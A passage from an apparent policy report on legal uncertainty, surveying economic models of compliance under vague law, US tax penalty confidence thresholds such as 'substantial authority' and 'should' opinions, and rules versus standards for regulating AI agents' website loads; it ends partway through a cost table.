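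Courts could also correct the firm's incentives by being stricter or more lenient, but they would need to know the harm at the best load and how the firm viewed its chances before it acted. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it did anything wrong, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the limit is. However, the firm would then pay even when its agent behaved reasonably, and lawmakers may have chosen a standard of reasonableness to prevent that.

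### Measuring compliance by the chance of success

Calfee and Craswell's analysis requires knowing the best level of behaviour to judge whether a firm is too careful or too careless. Raskolnikov thinks this is a serious limitation because economists have no theory of, for example, the best corporate reorganization, and many laws are probably far from the social optimum. He therefore measures compliance by the chance of success instead.

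In his model, a firm wants a benefit, b, which it keeps only if the authorities accept its position. The firm can strengthen its position at a cost. If x is the effort it puts into complying, C(x) the cost of that effort, and F(x) the probability of success, its expected gain is:

G(x) = bF(x) − C(x)

A higher x now means more care, and F(x) is the chance of a good outcome, the reverse of what they mean in Calfee and Craswell's model. Unlike in their model, a firm that loses its case gives up the benefit but pays no further penalty, at least in the basic version.

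Raskolnikov's main example is a company that can sell a business tax-free if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets to the buyer. Transferring nothing clearly fails the test, and transferring everything passes. A lawyer might guess that the line is at 60 per cent, think it probably lies between 50 and 70 per cent, and be almost certain that it lies between 40 and 80. The chance of success therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for low transfers, rising steeply in the middle and flattening out near 100 per cent. The company stops adding assets to the transfer when including more would cost it more than the extra chance of success is worth.

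He then reran Calfee and Craswell's simulations and calculated the chance of success for each choice. The same can be done for the firm that chooses a load on the retailer's website:

| Standard deviation of the limit | Requests the firm chooses | Chance that a court finds the load lawful | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear law) | 10,000 | 100% | $100 |
| 0.1 | 8,900 | 86% | $84 |
| 0.2 | 9,000 | 69% | $78 |
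| 0.4 | 10,000 | 50% | $75 |
| 0.5 | 10,500 | 46% | $75 |

As the law becomes less clear, the load first falls and then rises, while the chance of success falls throughout. The change in direction is Calfee and Craswell's ambiguous result. A load of 10,000 requests is best for society in both the first and fourth rows, but it is certain to be lawful in the first and has a 50% chance of being lawful in the fourth.

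Raskolnikov found that in all forty of Calfee and Craswell's simulated scenarios with symmetric uncertainty, clearer law led firms to take positions with a higher chance of success, at least over the realistic range of uncertainty. In nine of the forty, the pattern reversed when the law was extremely unclear. He discounts these reversals because in those cases a firm that made no effort to comply would still have a chance of success of 8 per cent or more, and sometimes over 20 per cent, whereas lawyers generally know that some conduct is plainly illegal. Clearer law also nearly always increased the firm's expected gain.

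Vague law may not make firms more law-abiding. In one simulation, clarifying a very unclear law lowers a company's effort from 0.58 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is certain compliance, but raises its chance of complying from 70 to 98 per cent. A regulator who saw only the effort might wrongly conclude that the company had become more aggressive. In 1972 the US Supreme Court assumed that uncertain meanings lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Both can be true, because when the law is unclear, people can stay further from where they expect the legal line to be and still be more likely to cross it.

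However, a firm's chance of success can rise without any change in behaviour that matters to other people, because when the law is clear, a small margin of safety is enough to make a position almost certainly lawful. In the table, the firm's chance of success falls from 86 to 69 per cent when the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but its load is almost the same, and the retailer's customers would not notice the difference. Raskolnikov's measure seems most useful when obeying the law has value in itself or when nobody can measure the harm. When the harm is measurable, it is probably better to look at it directly.

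Raskolnikov cautions that simulations are not proof and that his model does not show which probability of success is desirable. He assumes that costs rise smoothly, but a company might face a sudden jump, for instance if transferring more than half its assets required another regulator's approval. Such a jump could lead a rational firm to take a position that is more likely to lose than to win. Lawmakers may have good reasons to leave a law vague, such as the cost of working out the right rule in advance. Firms can also come to see a vague law as clearer than it is if their lawyers settle on a shared reading that no court has approved.

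### Which uncertainty a penalty should offset

So far the authorities have examined every position. In practice they miss many, and a firm that expects nobody to look has little reason to pay for a strong position. Raskolnikov's answer is a penalty that offsets the chance of escaping notice. If p is the probability that the authorities examine a position, a firm that loses should give up the benefit and also pay a penalty of:

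b × (1 − p)/p

Suppose the data is worth $100,000 to the firm, the firm's legal position has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the authorities have a 25 per cent chance of examining it. If they examine the position and it fails, the firm loses the $100,000 and pays a penalty of three times that amount, or $300,000. The firm keeps $100,000 if it is not examined and expects an average of $20,000 if it is (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000). Its overall expected gain is therefore 0.75 × $100,000 + 0.25 × $20,000, or $80,000. It would expect the same if the authorities examined every position and charged no penalty, so the penalty fully restores its incentive to strengthen its position.

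The same method has a very different effect when applied to legal uncertainty, because it would stop every firm from acting, however strong its legal position. To offset the firm's 80 per cent chance of winning, the penalty for losing would have to be 0.8/0.2, or four times the benefit. On average, the firm would then keep $80,000 and pay $80,000, so it would lose the cost of its efforts. A firm with a 95 per cent chance of winning would face a penalty of nineteen times the benefit, or $1.9 million, and would also expect to gain nothing. The penalty turns a vague standard into a complete ban, and it falls most heavily on the firms that tried hardest to comply. Raskolnikov points out that a lawmaker who wanted a ban would have enacted one.

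Calfee and Craswell sometimes recommend a multiplier that offsets legal uncertainty. They differ from Raskolnikov because they measure the payment differently. Their damages equal the harm to other people, so a firm that always expects to pay for the harm it does will still go ahead whenever the activity is worth more than the harm. Raskolnikov's penalty equals the firm's gain, so a multiplier that fully offsets the uncertainty leaves the firm no reason to go ahead. His conclusion is therefore stronger for sanctions that take away profits than for damages that compensate victims.

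The model fits actual behaviour poorly when detection is unlikely. It implies that firms should evade the law when the chance of scrutiny is very low, say below 10 per cent. Many US tax positions face a chance well below that, and actual civil penalties are much too small to make up for it, yet many sophisticated taxpayers take fairly cautious positions. Raskolnikov acknowledges that he cannot explain this. Something other than expected penalties, such as reputation or a sense of duty, presumably makes them cautious.

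### When uncertainty harms firms and when it helps them

Whether unclear law harms a firm depends on how the authorities enforce it. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) looked at firms that care about average profits but not about risk. They found that unclear law harms such firms when regulators concentrate on the worst violations, or when the penalty grows with the size of the violation.

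Baker and Raskolnikov give the example of an animal farm that US water law regulates more strictly if the authorities consider it a "significant" polluter. Suppose the farm captures 60 per cent of its waste, and its chance of a penalty equals the number of percentage points by which it falls short of the requirement. If the requirement is certain to be 60 per cent, the farm is safe. Suppose instead that the requirement is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the farm falls 20 points short and faces a 20 per cent chance of a penalty. At 40 per cent, it has captured 20 points more than necessary but gets no reward. Its overall chance of a penalty is therefore 10 per cent, although the average requirement is still 60 per cent. The farm could respond by capturing more waste, but Baker and Raskolnikov prove that it would still be worse off than under the clear requirement.

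Uncertainty about the inspection rate does not raise expected costs for firms that are indifferent to risk. A farm that knows inspectors will visit 20 per cent of farms has the same expected costs as one that thinks they will visit either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal probability, though a lower average rate would benefit both. A government can therefore keep its inspection plans secret without harming these firms, but keeping its reading of the law secret does harm them.

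Unclear law can help firms that need permission before they act. Suppose the farm must submit a plan to a cautious regulator, and each percentage point by which the plan exceeds the requirement adds one percentage point to its chance of approval. A plan to capture 60 per cent has no chance if the requirement is certain to be 60 per cent. If the requirement is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent, the plan has a 20 per cent chance half the time, or 10 per cent overall. The possibility of a strict reading does not hurt the farm, because the regulator would also reject the plan if the requirement were 60 per cent.

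Baker and Raskolnikov think that targeted enforcement is common, and they cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Three-quarters of the businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This fits the model, but it also fits simpler explanations. Managers may dislike risk even when shareholders do not, as Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge, and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit a business to paying more tax.

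In the simpler setting of Calfee and Craswell's model, where enforcement does not depend on the size of the violation, unclear law can lead firms to comply either more or less. In the table, the firm loses a lot when the law goes from clear to slightly unclear, but almost nothing when it goes from very to extremely unclear.

### When uncertainty helps society

Unclear law could also benefit society if the lawmaker lacks information that firms have. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, considers firms that gain different amounts from the same conduct and a regulator that cannot see how much each one gains. With a clear limit, firms below it go ahead even if they gain almost nothing, and firms above it hold back even if they would gain a great deal.

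One example comes from European competition law. The European Union generally bans certain restrictive agreements between suppliers and distributors, such as exclusive dealing, but exempts firms with market shares below 30 per cent. Firms find it hard to predict the European Commission's estimate of their market share because it depends on how the Commission defines the market.

Suppose the Commission fines a firm €10 million for an agreement if it estimates the firm's market share at above 30 per cent. Firm A has a true share of 25 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of an estimate above 30. Firm B has a true share of 35 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of an estimate above 30. Firm A will go ahead only if the agreement is worth more than €2 million to it, and firm B only if it is worth more than €8 million. If the Commission measured perfectly, firm A would go ahead for any gain, and firm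 B only for a gain of more than €10 million. The uncertainty therefore deters some firms below the threshold that have little to gain, and leads some firms above it that have much to gain to go ahead.

Lang proves that this kind of uncertainty improves welfare if it is not too large and the regulator has set the limit at the best level. In his numerical example, the improvement over clear law ranges from 30 to 305 per cent, depending on the assumptions. These figures are probably generous, because the example spreads gains and errors evenly across their ranges. This lets uncertainty match the ideal outcome almost exactly, which he notes does not hold in general. He does not recommend making laws vague on purpose, and he warns that vague limits could make regulators less accountable and lead firms to waste money gathering evidence.

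Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, reach a related conclusion for firms whose costs of care differ. Courts usually apply one standard of reasonable care to everyone. In their example, a firm with cost of care c that takes care x spends cx on care and causes expected accident costs of 1/x. The average firm has c = 1, so its best level of care is x = 1, and the court makes this the standard for all firms.

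A firm whose costs are a quarter of the average should ideally take twice as much care as the standard requires, but it has no reason to exceed the standard because meeting it already protects the firm from liability. A firm whose costs are two and a quarter times the average should ideally take only two-thirds as much care as the standard requires, but it meets the standard to avoid liability. Only firms whose costs are more than four times the average ignore the standard, and these are fewer than 5 per cent of firms under Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's assumptions. Almost all firms therefore take the same amount of care despite having very different costs.

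Uncertainty breaks up this bunching in two ways. The simpler is that nobody knows exactly how much care is enough. Firms with low compliance costs take extra care to be safe, while firms with high costs take less, so care varies with cost as it should.

Even perfectly rational firms may also judge what is "reasonable" partly from their own situation. An AI developer that finds testing cheap might assume that other developers do too, and conclude that courts will expect a lot of it. A developer that finds testing expensive might conclude that courts will expect less. Each would then do an amount of testing closer to what is best for a developer in its position. This seems less likely to matter for a large company with good lawyers, who would know what courts have required of others. It might also be hard to tell apart from a company persuading itself that the law requires whatever suits it.

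The effect also depends on the amount of uncertainty. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find that a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents because most firms take too much care, a moderate amount lowers it almost to the ideal level, and a large amount raises it again because firms take too little care. Their "moderate" level may be quite extreme in practice. Care follows the ideal fairly closely when the standard deviation is as large as the standard itself. At that level, a firm that took no care would have about a 16 per cent chance of escaping liability. That much uncertainty is unrealistic by Raskolnikov's test, although somewhat smaller amounts might still help.

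Lang finds that a little legal uncertainty helps, while Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find that it hurts. The main reason is that Lang's firms can only act or not act, while Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's firms can choose how careful to be. A little uncertainty therefore sorts Lang's firms but makes most of Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's spend too much on care. A company deciding whether to scrape a website is closer to Lang's model, and one deciding how many pages to request is closer to Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's. In both cases, any benefit from uncertainty depends on the regulator not knowing what each firm gains or spends. If the regulator could easily find out, it could write a rule that took this into account.

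### What people do in experiments

All these models assume that firms calculate their best response precisely. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested this assumption in a laboratory. Participants chose a position on a sliding scale that showed the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph. The legal standard was a threshold on this scale, and Hoeppner and Lyhs varied how unpredictable it was.

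Hoeppner and Lyhs's results follow Calfee and Craswell's prediction. Participants overcomplied, choosing positions below the optimum, only when the threshold varied little. As it varied more, they moved above the optimum, which is undercompliance, and compliant choices gradually became less common. This decline also fits Raskolnikov's claim that clearer law leads to more compliance.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Raskolnikov objects that the experiment included levels of unpredictability too high to represent real law, which would affect the undercompliance finding most. Baker and Raskolnikov add that the abstract set-up could represent uncertainty about facts or detection just as well as uncertainty about law. The result that most challenges the models is that even minimal unpredictability made individual behaviour erratic, although participants could see a graph of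 the payoffs on a screen. Firms with lawyers might do better, but they have no such graph.

Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested whether people treat legal uncertainty and detection uncertainty alike, as standard economic analysis does. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States each read one version of a hypothetical scenario, so they could not adjust their answers to look consistent across versions. The expected penalty was always the same, but the uncertainty came from vague law in some versions and from imperfect enforcement of clear law in others.

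The students were less willing to comply when the law was vague than when it was clear but imperfectly enforced. This gives some support to Raskolnikov's view that the two kinds of uncertainty need different treatment, though his argument concerns what penalties should do, not how people feel about them. The finding also makes it harder to believe that vagueness frightens people into good behaviour. A natural explanation is that many people feel bound to obey a clear law even when they are unlikely to be caught, but do not feel bound by a prohibition that may not exist.

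Feldman and Teichman asked students what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The effect may well be weaker in companies, where decisions pass through lawyers, managers and budgets, but people make those decisions too. A manager who would never let an agent log in with a stolen password might be comfortable letting it ignore a website's terms of service, even if the expected penalty for each were $2,500.

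## Confidence thresholds in United States tax practice

US tax law sets a minimum chance of success for doubtful positions. A taxpayer who loses a dispute always owes the missing tax with interest, and the strength of its legal position largely determines whether it also owes a penalty. The minimum is lower for taxpayers who disclose the position to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and higher for transactions that look like tax avoidance. Tax lawyers use standard phrases, ranging from "not frivolous" to "will", to tell clients how strong a position is.

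Taxpayers in the United States assess their own tax, so a company must often file a return and pay before anyone can say how a court would treat a particular deduction. If it lies, it faces a civil fraud penalty of 75 per cent of the unpaid tax and possibly prosecution. A company that reports the facts truthfully may still have to choose between two readings of the law, and *Tax Penalties and Tax Compliance* (Doran, 2009) shows that the penalty rules determine which readings it can safely choose.

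### Penalties for taxpayers and advisers

The main penalty for taxpayers, in section 6662 of the tax code, is 20 per cent of a "substantial" understatement. An understatement is the gap between the tax that a return should have shown and the tax that it did show. For most companies, it is substantial if it exceeds $10 million or a tenth of the correct tax (with a floor of $10,000), whichever is less. A taxpayer can usually escape the penalty by showing that it had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, for instance because it honestly misunderstood the law.

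According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, section 6694 penalises paid preparers who knew or should have known that a position was unreasonable. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 and half the preparer's income from the return. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to the greater of $5,000 and 75 per cent of that income. A firm that earned $300,000 from a return could therefore owe $150,000 even without wilful or reckless conduct. The term "preparer" can include a lawyer who only advises on how to report a completed transaction.

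Lawyers and accountants who deal with the IRS must also follow Circular 230, the Treasury Department's code of conduct. The Treasury can censure or fine them, or suspend or disbar them from practice before the IRS. Under Circular 230, they must tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and how disclosure could avoid them.

### From "not frivolous" to "will"

Only one of the six main confidence levels has a percentage in current regulations. The other percentages are customary, and tax lawyers do not fully agree on them. The ranges below combine estimates by Doran, Raskolnikov, and two practising tax lawyers, Rothman (2011) in *Tax Opinion Practice* and Wood (2024) in *How Tax Opinions Help Solidify Tax Positions And Prevent Penalties*. Rothman suggests that experienced tax lawyers are very reluctant to give such numbers.

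| Level | Chance of success | Source of the figure | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10–20% | Custom | Lets a lawyer argue the position in an audit or in court, but does not prevent penalties |
| Reasonable basis | 20–33% | Custom | Protects taxpayer and preparer if they disclose the position |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | Custom | Protects taxpayer and preparer without disclosure |
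| More likely than not | Over 50% | Regulations | Needed for tax shelters and similar transactions |
| Should | 60–85% | Custom | Satisfies contracts and cautious clients |
| Will | 85–95% or more | Custom | Satisfies contracts and cautious clients |

"Not frivolous" is a standard for advocates. Former Treasury regulations defined a frivolous position as one that is "patently improper". A lawyer may defend a position that is merely not frivolous when the IRS challenges a client, but may not advise the client to take it on a return. A formal opinion at this level could hurt the client, because the IRS could use it to show that the client knew the position was weak. Wood puts the level at 10 to 20 per cent, while Rothman's list has a question mark instead of a figure.

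"Reasonable basis" is the lowest level that protects a taxpayer from the penalty for a substantial understatement, and only if the taxpayer discloses the position. It is also enough to defeat a charge of negligence. The regulations describe it as a "relatively high standard" that a "merely arguable" position does not meet. The position must be reasonably based on at least one recognised legal authority, such as a statute, a court decision or an IRS ruling.

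Practitioners disagree most about what this level means as a percentage. Doran puts it at one in five, relying on a study by congressional staff. Rothman puts it at 20 to 30 per cent and Wood at roughly one in three. A company that disclosed its position and had a 25 per cent chance of winning would therefore be safe on Doran's figure but not on Wood's.

Part of the disagreement comes from the history of the term "reasonable basis". In 1985 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, replaced it with "realistic possibility of success" as the minimum standard for advice on tax returns. Federal regulations later defined the new phrase as about a one-in-three chance. Because the committee wanted a stricter standard, many lawyers assume that a reasonable basis means a chance of less than one in three. But the Treasury has tightened the definition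 of a reasonable basis since 1985, and Rothman thinks it may no longer be entirely safe to assume that it is the lower standard. The one-in-three standard has dropped out of the federal rules, although the accountants' professional body still uses it where a tax authority sets no standard.

"Substantial authority" protects a taxpayer who does not disclose the position to the IRS. The authorities supporting the position must be substantial in relation to those against it. The regulations give no percentage, but they allow for substantial authority on both sides of a question, so the threshold must be below 50 per cent. Doran and Wood put it at about 40 per cent, and Rothman at 35 to 40.

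Lawyers judge whether a tax position meets this threshold by weighing sources. A published IRS ruling counts for more than a private letter ruling issued to one taxpayer, and a private letter ruling more than ten years old counts for less than a recent one. A precedent counts for little if its facts are materially different from the taxpayer's. Textbooks and lawyers' opinions do not count, though the authorities they cite do.

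Courts decide for themselves whether a position had a reasonable basis or substantial authority. A taxpayer's reasonable but mistaken belief that the authority existed gives no direct protection, though it may help show good faith. A taxpayer who expected to lose is still protected if the authority existed.

"More likely than not" is the level with an official figure, a greater than 50 per cent chance that a court would uphold the position. The test also depends on what the taxpayer or preparer reasonably believed, so a lawyer's opinion can provide protection. Under US accounting rules, a company cannot record any benefit from a doubtful tax position unless the position is more likely than not to succeed. A position with a 45 per cent chance of success may therefore be safe from penalties and still add nothing to reported profits.

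The "should" and "will" levels have no specific effect under the penalty rules. Clients ask for them because they want more assurance than the law requires, or because a contract requires them. Rothman would give a "will" opinion only if there were no material risk of being wrong. Mergers of public companies usually close on "will" opinions. Spin-offs, in which a company distributes a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, commonly close on "should" opinions, because some of the legal requirements are vague and the IRS stopped giving advance rulings on them in 2003. Rothman puts "should" at 70 to 75 per cent, Raskolnikov at 65 to 85 and Wood at about 60.

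### A lost $10 million position

Suppose a company reports and pays tax of $40 million, and a court later decides that it should have paid $50 million because a deduction was not allowed. The $10 million gap is more than a tenth of the correct tax, so it is substantial. If the company has no other defence, what it owes depends on how strong the position was when it filed the return:

| Chance of success at filing | Owed without disclosure | Owed with disclosure |
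|---|---|---|
| 45% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 35% | $12 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $12 million | $12 million |

Interest is added to these amounts. At 45 per cent, the company has substantial authority and does not need to disclose. At 35 per cent, it probably has only a reasonable basis, so disclosure saves it $2 million, but the case is close because 35 per cent is at the bottom of Rothman's range for substantial authority. At 5 per cent, disclosure does not help, and an adviser who recommended the position could also face penalties.

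The penalty rules are stricter if the deduction came from a tax shelter, which the code defines as any arrangement with a "significant purpose" of tax avoidance or evasion. The company then needs substantial authority and a reasonable belief that it would more likely than not win. With a 45 per cent chance of winning, it would owe $12 million if it lost, whether or not it disclosed the deduction. The strictest rule applies to "reportable transactions", which the IRS has identified as having potential for tax avoidance. A company that fails to disclose one and loses pays a 30 per cent penalty and has no defence against it. The company would owe $13 million even if it had been 95 per cent sure of winning.

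At 35 per cent confidence, disclosure seems worthwhile only if the IRS is likely to examine the return anyway. Suppose the IRS examines one undisclosed position in ten and every disclosed one. If the company does not disclose, it has a 6.5 per cent chance of paying $12 million (0.1 × 0.65), an expected cost of $780,000. If it discloses, it has a 65 per cent chance of paying $10 million, an expected cost of $6.5 million. A company that cared only about money would not disclose. The expected costs would be equal only if the penalty were $90 million, or nine times the tax, instead of the actual one-fifth. Raskolnikov's formula gives the same $90 million for a one-in-ten chance of detection.

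The IRS has partly taken this choice away from large companies. In 2010 it announced that some of them would have to identify on their returns the tax positions for which they had set aside a reserve in their accounts.

### The ban on counting on no audit

Under the regulations on accuracy penalties, the possibility that the IRS will not audit a return, or will not raise a particular item, is "not relevant" to whether a position meets a threshold. A lawyer who could take that possibility into account would be able to approve almost any position. If the IRS audited one return in a hundred, a position with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in court would have a better than 99 per cent chance of costing the client nothing.

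Circular 230 applies the same principle to advisers. *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers* (Ventry and Borden, 2014) describes the rule that the Treasury adopted in 2014, under which a practitioner who gives written advice on a federal tax matter may not take into account the possibility that there will be no audit or that the auditor will miss the issue. An earlier version also ruled out counting on a settlement. In the same reform, the Treasury replaced rigid requirements for formal opinions with broader principles about using reasonable assumptions and considering all the relevant facts. The old requirements had led lawyers to attach disclaimers to nearly every email.

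The percentages in tax opinions measure only legal uncertainty. "A 40 per cent chance" means a 40 per cent chance of winning if the IRS knows about the position and challenges it. Leaving out the chance of an audit probably does a lot to keep opinions honest, but clients can still look up audit rates and multiply them by the chance of losing, without a lawyer's help. Ventry (2006), in *Lowering the Bar*, reports that the IRS audited fewer than 2 per cent of returns in every year of the 1980s.

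### The opinion that ended a merger

"Should" is a customary term in tax opinions with no statutory definition, yet it can decide whether a very large deal closes. Energy Transfer Equity, a US pipeline company, agreed to merge with its rival Williams in a deal originally worth about $33 billion. The merger could close only if Energy Transfer's law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that part of the transaction "should" be tax-free. Energy prices then fell, which made the deal much less attractive to Energy Transfer, and Latham said it could not give the opinion.

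Williams sued. In June 2016 a Delaware court found Latham's refusal reasonable and allowed Energy Transfer to withdraw, as Raskolnikov notes. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision the following year.

The courts did not have to decide whether the transaction was tax-free, and it might well have been. A lawyer who thought the tax treatment had a 62 per cent chance of surviving could have given a "more likely than not" opinion. On Wood's figures the lawyer could also have given a "should" opinion, but on Rothman's figures the lawyer would have had to refuse to give one. The contract did not say which percentage "should" meant, and it left the judgment to the law firm of a party that had come to regret the deal. Rothman observes that some clients value such conditions as a last chance to back out if their lawyer has second thoughts just before closing.

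### What the percentages mean

A 60 per cent chance of rain means that it rains on about 60 per cent of such days. A tax lawyer's estimate can't mean quite the same thing, because a court will usually decide a particular question only once. In *Probably?*, Lawsky (2009) distinguishes frequentist statements, about how often something happens over many trials, from subjectivist statements, about how strongly the speaker believes that it will happen, and argues that lawyers' probabilities are subjectivist. Rothman cites the lack of repeated trials as one reason tax lawyers dislike putting odds on their advice.

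Raskolnikov agrees that the probabilities are beliefs but thinks they can be turned into something like frequencies. A lawyer could ask many experts what share of its assets a company must transfer to satisfy the "substantially all" test. If 70 per cent of them drew the line at or below the amount the company plans to transfer, its chance of success would be 70 per cent. This makes the numbers usable in economic models, but the survey is usually hypothetical, so the result still depends on one lawyer's guess about what the experts would say.

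Two honest lawyers can therefore give different probabilities for the same position, and a single ruling cannot show that either was wrong. Checking their calibration over many positions would help in principle, but audits are rare and court cases rarer, so tax lawyers get little of the feedback they would need. Lawsky sees this as a reason to regulate how lawyers reach their opinions, because requiring them to gather facts and justify their conclusions may reduce overconfidence.

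Ventry and Borden see the lawyer's duty of care as a form of Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose a lawyer gives a position a 40 per cent chance, and then an appeals court rules for another taxpayer on similar facts. The lawyer thinks this ruling was twice as likely if the position is right as if it is wrong. The odds in favour therefore double from 40 to 60 to 80 to 60, or about 57 per cent, which moves the position from substantial authority to more likely than not. If an equally strong ruling had gone the other way, the odds would have halved to 20 to 60, or 25 per cent, and the client would have needed to disclose the position.

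This is a good description of how a careful lawyer should revise an estimate. It is less helpful on where the original 40 per cent came from, or how the lawyer knew that the ruling was twice as likely. The example makes the figures look more exact than they are. Small errors also have large consequences around the 50 per cent threshold. *Another Confluence of Legal Interpretation and Fact Finding* makes this point about 49 and 51 per cent.

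The same article (2019) points out that errors also build up. If a position depends on winning two separate issues, each with a 51 per cent chance, its overall chance is only about 26 per cent.

People also seem to dislike not knowing the odds. Shaviro (2013) quotes Lawsky's account of a classic experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix. Most people who must bet on red prefer the urn with the known mix, and most make the same choice when they must bet on black. No single belief about the unknown urn justifies both choices, because an urn with fewer than 50 red balls must have more than 50 black ones.

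Lawsky suggests that taxpayers may dislike the unknown odds that come with unclear law, in which case making the law more predictable could reduce compliance. Raskolnikov's simulations and Feldman and Teichman's experiment instead linked clearer law to more compliance. A dislike of unknown odds may still matter for a cautious taxpayer who expects an audit.

### How legal advice drifts

Raskolnikov argues that clients push legal advice towards weaker positions over time. Suppose lawyers begin by giving "should" opinions to companies that transfer 80 per cent of their assets under the "substantially all" test. The IRS does not challenge these deals, so lawyers come to treat 80 per cent as safe. They start giving "will" opinions at 80 per cent and "should" opinions to clients who transfer less. Transferring less is cheaper, so clients keep asking for it, and hardly anyone has a reason to push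 for stricter advice.

In Raskolnikov's account, lawyers mistake the lack of an IRS challenge for approval, when the IRS may simply not have had the staff to look. The law has not changed, so the same "should" opinion now covers a weaker position. In one of his simulations, which he calls rather extreme, a client's real chance of success falls from 91 to 19 per cent.

Legal advice is confidential, and Raskolnikov says his account is somewhat speculative and rests on his own time in practice and on conversations with other lawyers. The history of "reasonable basis" provides some independent support. When the ABA's committee replaced it in 1985, the committee explained that many lawyers had come to use the phrase for any "colorable claim", to take advantage of the chance that a return would not be audited. Ventry thinks the replacement was hardly stricter and in some ways lowered the standard.

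Other pressures limit drift. Advisers risk penalties and the loss of their licences, and shareholders in public mergers usually insist on "should" or "will" opinions. Regulators can also resist drift with little effort. IRS officials occasionally remind lawyers that they do not accept the "Wall Street Rule", the idea that the IRS cannot attack a tax treatment that the market has long accepted. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, likewise said that it did not accept a rule of thumb that errors of less than 5 per cent in a company's accounts do not matter.

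### How high the threshold should be

Doran thinks the current thresholds are too low. A taxpayer whose advisers tell her that the law plainly favours the government can still report the position that suits her, as long as it has a one-in-five chance of being upheld and she discloses it. If the chance is two in five, she need not disclose it.

Doran argues that penalties also define what counts as compliance, whereas most writers treat them only as a deterrent. In his view, lawmakers have to settle what compliance means before they ask how to encourage it. Because the government relies on taxpayers to assess themselves, he thinks compliance should mean a taxpayer's best effort to get the answer right. Taxpayers should report only positions that they reasonably and in good faith believe to be correct, which in most cases means positions that are more likely than not to succeed. He would also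 raise the standards for advisers and officials. At present, the government can avoid paying a winning taxpayer's legal costs if its own position had a one-in-five chance of success.

The traditional defence of lower thresholds, set out in the ABA's 1985 opinion, is that filing a return may be the first step in a dispute with the IRS, so a lawyer may help a client take a position that will probably lose, just as a lawyer may in court. Ventry finds this unconvincing because the IRS never sees most positions, whereas in court the other side is there to answer. The ABA's tax specialists had taken a similar view and proposed a stricter standard, which the ethics committee rejected.

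A better argument for lower thresholds is that strict ones also cause mistakes. If a hundred taxpayers each had a position with a 45 per cent chance of being lawful, a 50 per cent threshold would lead all of them to give up their positions, and about 45 would pay tax they did not owe. Courts would also hear fewer challenges to the government's reading of the law.

Some questions also have more than two possible answers. Rothman imagines a transaction that a court could treat in three ways, with chances of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. No treatment is more likely than not to be right, so a taxpayer held strictly to that threshold could not safely report the transaction. Doran's version might allow the 40 per cent treatment, since reporting it could be the taxpayer's honest best effort.

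Logue (2007), in *Optimal Tax Compliance and Penalties When the Law is Uncertain*, argues for relying less on thresholds and more on strict-liability penalties, which apply whenever a position fails, however strong it was. If the IRS examined every return, a 20 per cent penalty on the $10 million position would cost a company with a 90 per cent chance of success $200,000 on average, and a company with a 35 per cent chance $1.3 million. The expected penalty rises smoothly as the position weakens, and nobody has to decide whether the chance was 39 or 41 per cent. The drawback is that careful taxpayers who lose close cases pay as much as careless ones. Lawsky adds that taxpayers and lawmakers may systematically disagree about which positions are correct, and that this could justify fault-based penalties.

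Doran's argument seems strongest for positions that a taxpayer does not disclose, because the IRS may never learn that there was a question to settle. It is weaker when the taxpayer discloses the doubt and lets the government decide whether to challenge the position. A penalty-reform report excerpted by Tax Notes made the same distinction, defining an accurate return as one in which every position is either disclosed or more likely than not to prevail.

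Congress tried nearly the same rule for preparers in 2007. Preparers needed a reasonable belief that an undisclosed position would more likely than not succeed, while their clients still needed only substantial authority. If a client's position had a 45 per cent chance of success, the preparer therefore had a reason to urge a disclosure that the client did not need and might not want. In 2008 Congress lowered the preparer standard to substantial authority for ordinary transactions and made the change retroactive.

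## Writing AI law as rules or as standards

A confidence threshold sets how much legal uncertainty a taxpayer may accept. Lawmakers can also reduce the uncertainty itself by settling more of the law's content before anyone acts. They seldom settle all of it, because detailed law takes a lot of work to write and may turn out to be wrong. AI technology may also change before a statute about it takes effect.

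### What rules and standards cost

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) compares rules and standards by what they cost and when those costs arise. A lawmaker who wants to keep poisons out of the water supply can write a rule that lists the banned substances, but she must then pay for studies of each substance before the law takes effect. Or she can write a standard that bans releases of "hazardous" substances and leaves the courts to decide which ones are hazardous. The standard is cheap to write, but every factory then has to investigate its own waste and guess how a court would judge it, and every court has to hear the scientific evidence again.

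Suppose a regulator wants to limit how heavily AI agents may load other people's websites. A rule with a figure for each type of website would cost $10 million in studies and consultation, and after that each case would cost $1,000, because people only need to look up the figure. A ban on "unreasonable" loads would cost $1 million to pass and $20,000 a case in lawyers' and engineers' time. For n cases, the total costs are:

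Rule = 10,000,000 + 1,000n

Standard = 1,000,000 + 20,000n

The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $19,000 a case, so it becomes the cheaper form after about 474 cases.

| Cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
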